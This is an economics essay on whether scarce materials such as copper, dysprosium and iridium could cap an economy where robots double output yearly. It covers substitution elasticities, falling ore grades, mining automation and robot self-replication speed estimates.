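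In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. China announced wider controls in October and soon suspended them for a year, but it kept the April rules. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan's military of goods with both civilian and military uses, including some rare earths. Fifteen years after the first scare, substitution had reduced the harm that China's controls could do, but manufacturers still depended on its rare earths.

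| Scarce material | Replacement | Time taken | Growth of an economy that doubles every year over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rubber | Synthetic rubber | About 2 years, from losing the plantations to making as much as the country had used before the war | 4-fold |
| Chilean nitrate | Ammonia from air | 5 years, from the start of industrial work to the first plant | 32-fold |
| Cobalt in strong magnets | Neodymium, iron and boron | 5 years, from the price rise to the announcement | 32-fold |
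| Dysprosium in hybrid cars | Redesigned magnets and motors | 6 years, from the export cuts to the first model | 64-fold |

Rubber was the quickest to replace because the chemistry already existed. The times for the other cases run only to a first plant, announcement or model, and widespread use took years longer.

### When a fixed resource caps output

Whether such replacements can prevent a cap depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the percentage change in the ratio of their prices. If copper becomes 10% more expensive relative to aluminium and users respond by cutting their ratio of copper to aluminium by 5%, the elasticity is about 0.5.

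Economists often describe an economy that combines a resource with everything else by the formula

**Y = [s × R^((ε − 1)/ε) + (1 − s) × X^((ε − 1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε − 1))**

where *Y* is output, *R* is the yearly supply of the resource, *X* is everything else, *s* is the resource's initial share of income and *ε* is the elasticity. All three quantities start at 1. If the share is 5% and the elasticity is 0.5, this simplifies to

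**Y = 1 / (0.05/R + 0.95/X)**

If the resource stays fixed and everything else is multiplied by ten, output becomes 1 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9 times its starting level. As *X* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *R*^0.05 × *X*^0.95. The same tenfold increase then multiplies output by 8.9, and output has no cap. The next table applies the formula to other elasticities. In every row the resource starts with 5% of income and its supply stays fixed.

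| Elasticity | Output if everything else grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | Cap on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 61 | 328 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | 708 | None |

There would be plenty of warning of a bottleneck, because the resource's share of income would climb. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, that share rises from 5% to 34% after a tenfold increase in other inputs relative to the resource, and to 84% after a hundredfold increase. Nothing comparable has happened in industrial economies, apart from brief jumps in the share of oil.

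Innovation that saves the resource raises the cap in proportion. If one tonne can do what two did before, the cap in the example rises from 20 to 40. Doubling the supply has the same effect. Near the cap, output can therefore grow only as fast as supply and resource-saving technology together, as in the identity at the start of the argument. To keep doubling every year, an economy would have to double the cap every year too.

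The elasticity also rises with the time people have to adapt, as the American response to expensive fuel showed. A boom might fit several doublings into the time that users need to redesign their products. The low elasticities at the top of the table could then apply for much of the boom, even if the higher ones are right in the long run.

### The conditions from 1974

The example assumes a resource that is available in a fixed amount every year, like sunlight or farmland. In 1974 several economists studied the harsher case of a finite stock that people use up, such as oil. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* that if the elasticity is below 1 and technology does not improve, a finite stock can produce only a finite total of output, so consumption must eventually fall towards zero. If the elasticity is above 1, the economy can manage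 without the resource.

In the borderline case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, the result depends on shares of income. Robert Solow found that a constant population could maintain its consumption forever if capital's share exceeded the resource's share, because investment in machines could make up for the dwindling resource. Joseph Stiglitz allowed the population to grow and found that consumption per person can avoid falling only if the rate of technological progress is at least the population growth rate multiplied by the resource's share.

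With population growing at 1% a year and a resource share of 5%, technology needs to improve by only 0.05% a year to keep output per person from falling. A robot workforce that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69%, so keeping output per robot from falling would require technology to improve by about 3.5% a year, several times the usual American rate of around 1%. Robots doing research might well achieve that, but the calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is optimistic over such short periods.

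Solow also wrote in 1974 that if substitution is very easy, "the world can, in effect, get along without natural resources". Fix (2021), in *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?*, calls this a delusion. He and the ecological economists are right that people may depend heavily on a resource with a small share of income. But he reads Solow's conditional statement as a claim that substitution is very easy. Solow also considered the opposite case, in which output per unit of resource has an upper limit not far above today's level, and concluded that catastrophe would then be unavoidable. The disagreement is about how easy substitution is, which varies by material.

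### Aluminium for copper

Copper's largest use is carrying electricity, and aluminium is a good substitute there. Aluminium conducts 61% as well for the same cross-section, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current. Because aluminium is less than a third as dense, the thicker wire weighs only half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Binder estimates that motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which would be acceptable in most factories.

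Replacing all the copper mined each year would take about 12 million tonnes of aluminium, or roughly a sixth of what smelters now produce. Doubling the world's stock of goods that contain copper, with aluminium in place of the added copper, would take about five and a half years of aluminium production, instead of 35 years of copper mining. Smelting that much aluminium would use around 5,600 terawatt-hours of electricity, a little under a fifth of what the world generates in a year. Aluminium couldn't replace all copper, since people also use copper in plumbing, alloys and heat exchangers, but it could relieve most of the pressure from falling ore grades.

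When copper became expensive in the mid-1960s, American builders put aluminium wiring in about two million homes. The wires worked loose from their screws and oxidised, and the joints overheated. A survey for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission found that connections in these homes were far more likely to become fire hazards than those in homes with copper wiring. Better alloys and connectors have since solved most of the problem. But the flaw appeared only after years of use in real houses, and a boom could not easily avoid similar delays in discovering flaws.

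### Metals without good substitutes

Graedel and colleagues are much less optimistic about copper, which they list with chromium, manganese and lead among the widely used metals that have no good substitute in their major uses. Their study is the most systematic on the subject. For each of 62 metals, they identified the uses that made up at least 80% of consumption in 2008, asked designers and materials scientists for the best available replacement, and rated its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

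Tungsten is a typical case. Half of it goes into very hard cutting tools, where boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Molybdenum is a good substitute in filaments, electrodes and tool steels. None of the 62 metals had an exemplary substitute in every major use. For a dozen, the substitutes in the major uses were inadequate or seemed not to exist. These included rhenium, which is needed for jet engines, and dysprosium and yttrium, whose export China now controls. Argus, which tracks commodity prices, reported that yttrium oxide in Europe became more than forty times as expensive during 2025.

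Graedel and colleagues disagree with Binder about copper mostly because they apply a demanding standard, judging a replacement by how well it performs. A booming economy could function with bulkier motors. They also go too far in claiming that price often makes no difference because no suitable material exists at any price.

People can also replace the whole product. Europium scored badly because fluorescent lamps depended on it. LED lamps, which need very little europium, have since taken over most of that market.

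Three hard cases show how differently the lack of a substitute can affect growth.

**Dysprosium** makes up 2–4% of the mass of a heat-resistant magnet. It occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so Binder estimates that miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Large machines can use motors without permanent magnets, though these are bulkier or less efficient. Substitution is harder in robot joints, because a heavier motor in the wrist requires a stronger one in the shoulder.

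**Iridium** is a catalyst in one type of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Each gigawatt of capacity takes about 400 kg of iridium, and the world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year, enough for less than 20 gigawatts. Making all of today's hydrogen with these electrolysers would take about thirty years of iridium production at the current rate. But alkaline electrolysers make hydrogen without iridium, so the shortage limits the use of one design but not the supply of hydrogen.

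**Phosphorus** has no substitute in food, because every living cell needs it. Unlike nitrogen, it isn't available from the air. But phosphate rock is plentiful, with reserves equal to about 300 years of current mining, and farms could recover much more phosphorus from manure and sewage. Because robots don't need food, a robot-driven boom would add little to demand for phosphorus except through batteries that contain phosphate.

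### What robots could speed up

Bosch's search for a catalyst is the kind of work that more researchers could speed up. His team ran 24 small test reactors day and night for years. A robot workforce could build 24,000 and try most of the mixtures at once. AI could also predict which mixtures were worth trying.

Early results from automated laboratories were mixed. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none was new, and that the error arose largely because the software had misread the X-ray measurements. Better AI should make fewer such mistakes, and the robots worked remarkably fast whether or not the compounds were new.

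Durability tests are harder to speed up. Bosch needed long trials to find out whether a catalyst would last, and avoiding overheating only delayed the failure of his steel tubes. Engineers can raise the temperature or pressure to make materials age faster, but this sometimes causes faults that don't appear in normal use. Testing would take less time in a boom if machines needed to last only two years, because engineers wouldn't have to prove that they would last for twenty.

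Robots could also shorten the time it takes to bring a substitute material from the laboratory to the factory. Carmakers often keep an expensive material because a new motor would mean new tooling, new suppliers and months of retraining. Robots that can learn a new task from a software update would remove the need for retraining and for some of the other changes. The wartime rubber programme took about two years with human builders, so with robots a few months seems possible for a substitute that chemists already understand.

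Research can't change the properties of the elements, and chemists have already measured all the stable ones. Among these, only silver conducts electricity better than copper at room temperature, and silver is far scarcer. New compounds and structures are more promising, since people have made only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A strong magnet made from iron and nitrogen, or a practical room-temperature superconductor, would ease several shortages at once. It is still unknown whether such materials can exist at a useful cost. Greater intelligence can help researchers find out sooner, but it can't guarantee that the materials will be feasible.

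### Substitutes come from the same economy

The strongest reason to doubt that substitution could sustain a boom is that the substitutes must come from the same expanding economy. In the past, one industry at a time ran short and drew what it needed from the others. If everything doubles every year, aluminium producers will already be struggling to double their output when copper users switch to aluminium and add to the demand.

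Replacing a rare material with an abundant one usually adds little to demand for the abundant one, because the abundant material's industry is already much larger than the rare one's. If aluminium had to take over all of copper's uses within two years while the economy doubled annually, aluminium output would have to rise about 4.6-fold instead of fourfold.

The objection is much stronger when the substitute is also rare. Graedel and colleagues note that the best replacement for a rare earth or a platinum-group metal is generally another metal from the same group, with the same supply risk. For example, terbium can replace dysprosium in magnets, but the ores contain several times less terbium than dysprosium.

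Even abundant substitutes allow only a limited number of doublings. The Earth's crust contains roughly a thousand times as much aluminium as copper, so replacing copper with aluminium allows about ten doublings at most. Energy would probably become scarce well before then. Making ammonia from air and aluminium from common rock takes a great deal of energy, and many other substitutions also ease a material shortage by using more energy. Energy itself has no substitute, although one source can replace another, as in Binder's switch from oil to solar power.

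## Finding and extracting poorer deposits

Efficiency and substitution reduce the need for a scarce material, but miners have also kept producing more of it. The stock of copper ore worth mining has grown even as they dug it up. Estimated world copper reserves rose from 325 million tonnes at the end of 1995 (Philibert and Arndt, 2025, *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*) to 980 million by 2025 (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary for the metal).

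| Year | Reserves (million tonnes) | Mine output that year | Mined since 1970 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 280 | 6 | – |
| 1995 | 325 | 10.5 | 210 |
| 2025 | 980 | 23 | 720 |

Between 1995 and 2025, miners extracted about 510 million tonnes, more than the total reserves in 1995. Yet reserves in 2025 were three times as large as in 1995.

Before a company can count ore as a reserve, it must drill enough holes to measure the deposit, and a qualified geologist must take legal responsibility for the estimate. Drilling is expensive, so companies rarely prove ore that they won't mine for decades. As they mine the proven ore, they drill further out and deeper to prove more.

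Higher prices also account for much of the growth in reserves. Philibert and Arndt note that copper costs roughly twice as much as it did in the 1990s, after inflation, so some poor rock is now worth mining even without better mining methods.

New deposits contributed less than one might expect. S&P Global (2025) finds that discoveries of major copper deposits, those with at least 500,000 tonnes of metal, remain stagnant. Since 2007 the industry has increasingly preferred to expand deposits at or near existing mines, which can add a lot of copper. According to S&P Global's *Copper RRS 2025* (2026), the ten largest producers added 131 million tonnes of reserves between 2015 and 2024, nearly six years of world output. Estimates of the size of recent discoveries will also grow, because companies keep drilling for decades after the first find.

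### Falling grades and better methods

In 1900 a typical copper mine worked ore containing about 2% copper. The average is now about 0.5%, so each tonne of metal requires four times as much ore.

Mines could use such poor ore partly because of flotation, which spread in the early 20th century. Mills grind the ore to powder, mix it with water and chemicals, and blow air through the mixture. Copper minerals stick to the bubbles and rise as froth, while most of the worthless rock sinks. Around the same time, companies began to dig up whole hillsides with steam shovels instead of following rich veins underground. The machines then grew much larger. David Humphreys, a former chief economist of the mining company Rio Tinto, told the podcast Highgrade that the largest haul truck carried about 30 tonnes in the early 1960s and carries almost 500 today.

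Companies later began leaching copper from ore. They soak heaps of ore with acid, which dissolves the copper, and then use electricity to extract the metal from the solution. Sánchez and Hartlieb cite Tilton's finding that leaching and larger trucks, shovels and drills drove the recovery in American copper mining productivity.

Most of the data in the next table come from *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production* (Rötzer and Schmidt, 2020). The figures for rock moved are calculated from the paper's ore grades and waste ratios, assuming mills recover 85% of the copper.

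| | 1930 | 1970 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ore grade | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Share of mining in open pits | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Tonnes of waste rock per tonne of ore in open pits | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Tonnes of rock moved in open pits per tonne of copper | 145 | 260 | 590 |
| Energy per tonne of copper (gigajoules) | 70 | 53 | 69 |

Producing a tonne of copper took no more energy in 2010 than in 1930, although open-pit miners had to move four times as much rock to get it. Energy use per tonne fell between 1930 and 1970, then rose by 30% over the next forty years because better methods only partly made up for poorer ore.

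Chile had a similar experience more recently. Guiomar Calvo and colleagues found in 2016 that the grade of Chilean copper ore had fallen by about 25% in ten years. Production rose by 30% and energy use by 46%, so each tonne took about 12% more energy to produce.

### Oil and gas from shale

Geologists had long known that shale, a fine-grained rock, holds large amounts of oil and gas, but the fuel could not flow through it to a well. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, began drilling into the Barnett Shale in 1981. It took the company until 1998 to find a cheap way to crack the rock with high-pressure water, a technique known as fracking. Other companies then combined fracking with wells that turn sideways and run through the shale for a kilometre or more.

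American output of oil from shale and similar rocks grew from less than 1 million barrels a day in 2010 to more than 4 million in 2014, doubling in less than two years on average. The country's proven oil reserves more than doubled between 2008 and 2022. The shale expansion is about the best example of an energy industry opening up poor deposits fast enough to matter in a boom.

But the rapid growth followed seventeen years of trial and error and happened when oil cost around $100 a barrel. The drillers could also hire rigs and crews from the world's largest oil-service industry. A robot-driven boom might shorten the search for a method, but every industry would be competing for equipment.

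Shale wells also decline quickly, typically losing more than half of their output in the first year. As with other short-lived equipment, this would matter less in a boom than at ordinary growth rates, when companies must keep drilling just to maintain output.

### What a lower grade costs

Digging up and grinding a tonne of rock costs about the same whether it contains a lot of copper or a little. Mining costs per tonne of metal therefore rise roughly as one over the grade:

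**cost per tonne of copper = a / g + b**

Here *g* is the ore grade, *a* is the cost of mining and milling a tonne of ore, and *b* is the cost of smelting and refining a tonne of metal. The second term doesn't depend on the grade, because mills turn both rich and poor ores into a concentrate with 20–30% copper. If the grade halves, the first term doubles.

Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016), in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs*, tested how ore grade and mine depth relate to energy use, using 191 data points from 28 copper operations. At mines that grind their ore and use flotation, a combination of depth and the inverse of ore grade accounted for 63% of the variation in energy use at surface mines and 84% at underground mines. They found no significant effect of grade or depth at mines that use leaching, perhaps because leaching avoids fine grinding.

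In 2015, Florian Fizaine and Victor Court compared 34 metals and found a weaker relationship, in which total energy use is proportional to one over the grade to the power of 0.6. Halving the grade then raises energy use by about 50%. The two results are compatible if mining and milling use about half of the energy and smelting uses the rest. But metals such as gold and iron differ in chemistry as well as in grade, so a comparison between metals may not show how energy use changes as the ore of one metal gets poorer.

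The rule probably understates how much harder very poor ores are to process. Their copper minerals often come in smaller grains, so mills must grind the rock more finely as well as grind more of it.

The rule also describes mines at a given level of technology, so it doesn't settle why grades have fallen. Many writers think they have fallen because the good ore is running out. James West argued in 2011 that the decline mostly reflects technological progress, since flotation and giant trucks made it profitable to mine rock that earlier miners ignored.

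If depletion had been the main cause of falling grades, copper should have become more expensive as grades fell. For most of the 20th century it did not, which supports West. Since the early 2000s, grades have continued to fall and prices have been much higher. Depletion is a better explanation for this period, although high prices also make it profitable for companies to process poor rock that they would otherwise have dumped.

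Copper ore grades may fall more slowly from now on. Philibert and Arndt estimate that the average is now 0.58% and expect it to fall only to about 0.53% by 2050, even if copper production doubles. Their forecast covers only that one doubling, over 25 years.

### A model in which technology offsets depletion

Schwerhoff and Stuermer built a model to explain how extraction could grow so much without a lasting rise in prices. In the model, mining firms buy machines that each work on only one grade of ore. As the firms exhaust one grade, they pay for research into machines for the next.

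Research has diminishing returns. Suppose that one round of it lowers the poorest workable grade from 1% to 0.5%, a drop of half a percentage point. Another round at the same cost gets only from 0.5% to 0.25%. In symbols, the poorest workable grade is

**O = e^(−μN)**

where *N* is the amount of extraction technology and *μ* measures how far each new machine lowers the grade.

Geology makes up for this. The model assumes that the amount of metal at each grade is proportional to one over the grade, so each halving opens up the same quantity of metal. The total that research has made available is then

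**S = δμN**

where *δ* measures how plentiful the metal is. Reserves grow in proportion to technology, and every tonne costs the same amount of research. This leads to a constant price,

**p = (1/η + ψ) / (δμ)**

in which 1/*η* is the cost of inventing a machine and *ψ* the cost of building it. Robots could make copper cheaper in this model by reducing both costs, but they could not change *δ*.

The copper record fits the geological assumption quite well. Between 1930 and 1970, miners produced roughly 120 million tonnes while the average grade fell from 1.7% to 1.3%. Over the next forty years, they produced about 400 million tonnes while it fell to 0.7%. That is around 300 million tonnes per halving of the grade in the first period and 450 million in the second. One would expect this increase if Schwerhoff and Stuermer are right that metals follow a log-normal distribution, in which poor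 deposits hold far more metal in total than rich ones.

The model is less convincing about costs. It assumes that once firms have the right machine, extracting a tonne of metal costs the same from poor ore as from rich ore. This leaves out the extra rock that mills have to grind when the ore is poor. The assumption is a reasonable simplification of the past given the flat energy use between 1930 and 2010, but the increase since 1970 does not support it.

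Schwerhoff and Stuermer also assume that the supply of poor ore is unlimited, with the total approaching infinity as the grade approaches zero. They defend this by calculating that the copper in the Earth's crust would last 483 years if extraction kept growing by 2% a year, and they call such periods close enough to infinity for practical purposes. If extraction doubled every year, the copper would last only 26 years, which is too short to treat as infinite.

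The problem would appear well before then. Once a boom was under way, each year's mining would roughly equal everything mined in all previous years. If each halving of the ore grade made the same amount of metal available, each year would need as many halvings as all the years before it, but only about seven halvings separate today's copper ore from ordinary rock.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer note in an earlier version of their paper that, even in their own framework, the economy can stop growing if the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and the metal's average concentration in the crust is close to zero.

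### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed that the supply of poorer ore does not continue smoothly down to ordinary rock. In ore, copper atoms form minerals of their own, mostly compounds with sulphur, and a mill can separate the grains. In ordinary rock, Skinner argued, copper atoms mostly sit inside the crystals of common silicate minerals, where they replace other atoms. To free them, a refinery would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

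Skinner thought that very little copper lay between these two states. Geologists call the boundary the mineralogical barrier, and for copper they usually put it at a grade of around 0.1%. Nickel, zinc, lead, tin and gold should have similar barriers, but iron and aluminium should not, because they make up a large part of ordinary rock.

Nobody has established whether the barrier is real. Michael Gerst examined copper deposits in 2008 and, as Schwerhoff and Stuermer report, could neither confirm nor refute it. Companies have no commercial reason to sample rock that is too poor to mine, so data are scarcest for the low grades where they would be most useful. Copper inside a silicate crystal is certainly much harder to extract. The supposed gap in grades is more controversial, and it is unclear how much metal occurs in ores just above the barrier or in small sulphide grains below it.

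An economy growing at 3% a year would not face this question for some time, since today's ore is about five times as rich as the supposed limit. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would already be mining ore with a grade of about 0.15%.

Deeper deposits might provide more copper without crossing the barrier. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate by Kesler and Wilkinson that deposits within 3.3 kilometres of the surface contain 89 billion tonnes of recoverable copper, about sixteen times the usual figure for resources. That would allow about four more doublings of mining. Philibert and Arndt doubt that people will ever find most of it, because common survey methods give reliable information only to a depth of a few hundred metres.

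### Why mining productivity stalled

Since 2000, improvements in mining methods seem not to have kept pace with depletion. Humphreys (2019), in *Mining productivity and the fourth industrial revolution*, argues that the gains from larger equipment in larger mines are fading, and finds little evidence that digital technology has replaced those gains. Mining productivity fell by half between 1997 and 2023, while manufacturing productivity more than doubled, according to OECD data reported in *Innovation slump drags mining productivity down*.

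A less worrying explanation is that the decline was a side effect of high prices. When China's demand pushed up metal prices in the 2000s, companies rushed to increase output with little regard for costs, as McKinsey's *Productivity in mining operations* describes. High prices also keep poor mines open, which lowers average productivity even if no mine gets worse. Tilton's *Cyclical and secular determinants of productivity* (2014) compared this kind of explanation with the view that technology can no longer keep up with depletion.

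Productivity has only partly recovered since prices fell, which suggests that high prices were not the only cause of its decline. According to McKinsey's *Has global mining productivity reversed course?*, productivity has risen since 2013 but was still about 25% below its level in the mid-2000s. Since 2018 it has improved by only about 1% a year. McKinsey's index counts all the rock that mines move, not just the metal they produce, so falling grades can explain little of the shortfall. Deeper pits and longer hauls probably explain more.

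Humphreys told Highgrade that his conclusion was provisional, and that it is dangerous to argue against a century of progress. His conclusion was also about sensors, driverless trucks and better software. Robots that could do every job in a mine would be a much larger change than these.

### What free labour would save

Driverless trucks are the most advanced form of mining automation. Philibert and Arndt report that the Australian company Fortescue ordered 360 autonomous battery-electric trucks. In May 2025 the Chinese state company Huaneng began using 100 driverless electric trucks at one coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

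Driverless trucks have so far brought useful but modest savings. B2B Local (2025) reports that each of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks worked 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that costs fell by 15%. Rio Tinto published similar figures in 2018, where the extra hours were over one year and the cost saving applied only to loading and hauling. Seven hundred hours is 8% of a year. Large mines already work day and night, so they gain less from machines that can run around the clock than a factory with one shift would.

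Flanagan's figures allow a rough estimate of what free labour would save. American copper mines and plants employed about 13,000 people in 2025, and the mines produced copper worth $11 billion. If each employee cost $120,000 a year, labour costs were about 14% of the value of output. Employment figures may leave out some contractors, and costs are normally lower than revenue, so labour might make up a fifth of costs or slightly more. Energy has a similar share. The consultancy AME put it at 20% of mine-site operating costs for the copper producer Freeport-McMoRan in 2016.

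Saving a fifth of the cost would compensate for a fall in ore grade from 0.5% to about 0.4%, so free labour inside the mine would offset only a small part of the decline that a boom might cause. Robots would also make the trucks, mills and power stations that mines buy, which could save considerably more.

But fast growth would push costs up, because equipment would be in such demand elsewhere. A new copper mine often costs around $20,000 for each tonne of yearly capacity. For a 10% return, investors need $2,000 per tonne of copper. If they could double their money every year by building robots, they would want around $14,000 per tonne from a mine with the same construction cost, well above the 2025 copper price of about $9,700. Other industries would face the same problem, but mining needs more equipment per dollar of output than most. Robots would have to make mines much cheaper to build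 before copper became cheaper.

### Exploration, depth and the seabed

Robots might help most with exploration, which depends on how many places people can afford to search. Deep drilling is currently too expensive to do without strong signs of a deposit. Cheap robot rigs could drill many more holes, and the results would give AI systems better data for choosing where to drill next.

AI's record in finding deposits is still short. KoBold Metals, a Californian company that uses machine learning to guide exploration, is developing the Mingomba deposit in Zambia, whose ore contains more than 3% copper, at least six times the world average. Previous owners had already drilled there, so the project is better evidence that rich deposits remain undeveloped than that AI can find them.

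Deep mining would be easier without people. In the deepest South African gold mines, more than three kilometres down, the rock can be hotter than 60°C, and operators spend heavily on cooling and ventilation. Robots don't need air, and electric ones produce no exhaust, though their motors and electronics would still need some cooling. A company could also accept losing a few machines in a rockfall.

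Lifting the ore would not take a prohibitive amount of energy. Raising enough 0.5% ore for a tonne of copper through three kilometres takes at least 7 gigajoules, about a tenth of the energy used to produce a tonne of copper in 2010. High rock pressure is a harder problem because it can make tunnels collapse or burst. The owner of Canada's Kidd Creek mine, which is almost three kilometres deep, knew of more ore below but shelved a plan to reach it because of technical and economic difficulties.

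Small robots could also make some mines more selective. Companies moved to giant pits partly because following a rich vein took a lot of skilled labour. If robots dug out only the vein, mines would have much less rock to crush. This would do little for porphyry deposits, the most important source of copper, where the copper minerals are spread thinly through a huge mass of rock.

Loose nodules the size of potatoes lie on the floor of the Pacific and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The Clarion–Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly twice the reserves on land, and about 230 million tonnes of copper, a quarter of the reserves on land.

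The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government in April 2025 for permission to mine there, and later that year declared reserves of 51 million tonnes of nodules. The nodules are around 1% copper, so these reserves hold about as much copper as the world produces in a week. In a 2022 trial, the company's remotely operated collector gathered about 4,500 tonnes of nodules at a depth of more than four kilometres.

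Machines can already mine the seabed, so law and environmental damage are probably bigger obstacles than a lack of robots. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining in international waters, has spent years negotiating rules for commercial production. It operates under a treaty that the United States has not joined. Researchers who returned to the site of a 1979 mining test found the tracks still visible after 44 years, although some animals had come back.

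### Rock, water and waste

Breaking rock takes energy no matter how good the workers are. Philibert and Arndt report that crushing and grinding take about 37% of the energy used in mining. Developers of pulsed power, which sends electric arcs through rock to break it from the inside, hope to save up to 80% of the electricity used in this step. Philibert and Arndt also cite an estimate that mining is on average about one third efficient. If so, better machines could cut mining's energy use by at most two thirds, enough to offset a fall in ore grade from 0.5% to about 0.17%.

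Supplying enough water is mostly a matter of building more desalination plants. Copper production takes 50 to 100 litres of water per kilogram, and many of the largest mines are in deserts. Desalination plants in northern Chile now supply mines with 8,000 litres a second and should supply 25,000 by 2028, which would be more than Chile's entire present copper output needs. Removing the salt and pumping the water to a mine 3,000 metres above sea level adds roughly 4 gigajoules per tonne of copper, which is noticeable but small compared with the energy used in the rest of the process.

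Humphreys estimates that mines generate about 80 billion tonnes of waste a year, and that the amount is rising two or three times as fast as metal production. Mills leave most of their waste as tailings, a wet sludge that companies usually store behind dams. In 1998 a dam at the Los Frailes mine in Spain burst and released 4 to 5 million cubic metres of acid tailings into the local rivers. Robots could monitor dams continuously, or dry and stack the tailings so that they don't flow, but would still need somewhere to put them. They could also reprocess old tailings, which contain about 100 million tonnes of copper worldwide, or a little over four years of mine production.

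In situ leaching would avoid most of the digging, grinding and waste. Operators pump a solution into the ground, let it dissolve the metal, and pump it back out. Companies already mine uranium this way in Kazakhstan, the United States and Australia. If it worked for copper in general, lower grades would no longer mean crushing more rock, and cost would depend much less on grade. Most copper ore, however, is not permeable enough for the solution to flow through. Researchers have used electric fields to draw the solution through samples of porphyry ore, but so far only in the laboratory.

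## How fast an economy built by robots could grow

Whether mines could keep up with a boom depends on how fast the economy would grow. The estimate that it could double about once a year comes from calculations that assume human labour no longer limits growth.

### When workers can be manufactured

The economist Anton Korinek told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the Industrial Revolution moved the economy from depending mainly on land to depending mainly on labour. About two thirds of output now goes to pay workers. Economists often approximate such an economy by

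**Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)**

where *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, and *L* is labour. If the machines double while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26%. After a second doubling, the economy has four times as many machines but only 1.6 times as much output. Worn-out machines meanwhile need replacing at the same rate as before, so replacements eventually absorb all the investment. Lasting growth therefore has to come from better technology or more people, and people take about two decades to raise and train.

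If robots could do all the work, factories could produce the economy's labor as well as its capital. Doubling both doubles output, so growth need not slow as the economy expands. Natural resources would then be the main input that the economy couldn't manufacture, so their scarcity could matter more than it does now.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide the boom into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, for example through phones that watch what each worker does and suggest improvements. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and another twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

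That seems high, since the best firms often have better products and equipment as well as better management. A tenfold increase in physical output, which is more than three doublings, would also be a large boom in itself and would need far more metal and energy even before robots replaced any workers.

In the next stage, robots and other machines run whole factories and build their own replacements. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products. Small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones, but nobody has built general-purpose machines of this kind.

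The estimate of about a year applies to the start of the robot stage, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI. Davidson and Hadshar reach it in two ways.

**Factories making factories.** They put the value added by US manufacturing in 2022 at $2.6 trillion and its capital at $5.4 trillion (their note misprints both as billions). At that rate, manufacturers would take about two years to add value equal to their capital. Slow construction and labour costs would lengthen that time, but working around the clock would shorten it, and better management by AI might cut it by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

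An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories would also have to pay for themselves much sooner than they do now, and building them quickly costs more, so the estimated payback time rises to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers as well might halve that time.

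The official figures broadly support the manufacturing estimate. Opportimes' *Manufacturing Industry and GDP in the United States* gives the government's figure for value added in 2022 as $2.79 trillion, 7% more than Davidson and Hadshar use. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which copies the official capital accounts, shows $2.81 trillion of capital in non-durable manufacturing (such as food and chemicals) alone, so $5.4 trillion for the whole sector is plausible. The official accounts also count past research and software as capital, and a robot factory would not have to recreate these.

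Davidson and Hadshar also assume that labour is very roughly half of production costs. Official data in FRED's *Wages and salaries* (2026) put manufacturing wages and salaries at $1.02 trillion in 2022. That is 37% of value added, or somewhat more with pensions and insurance, so "half" is a little high.

Dividing capital by output also overstates the doubling time, because new machines start producing before the old ones have finished copying themselves. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time based on the official value-added figure is about 16 months, ignoring wear.

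A more serious problem is that factories depend on industries that need much more capital. In 2014 American mining, including oil and gas, had $2.27 trillion of capital, according to CEIC, and produced $418 billion of value added, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). That is more than $5 of capital for each dollar of yearly value added, compared with about $2 in manufacturing. So an estimate for factories alone can't show how fast the whole chain of production could grow.

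Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, as in their figure for the whole economy. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, the doubling time falls to about six weeks in a little over five years. They estimate that rats can multiply that fast in good conditions, and they use rats and fruit flies as rough guides to the maximum speed.

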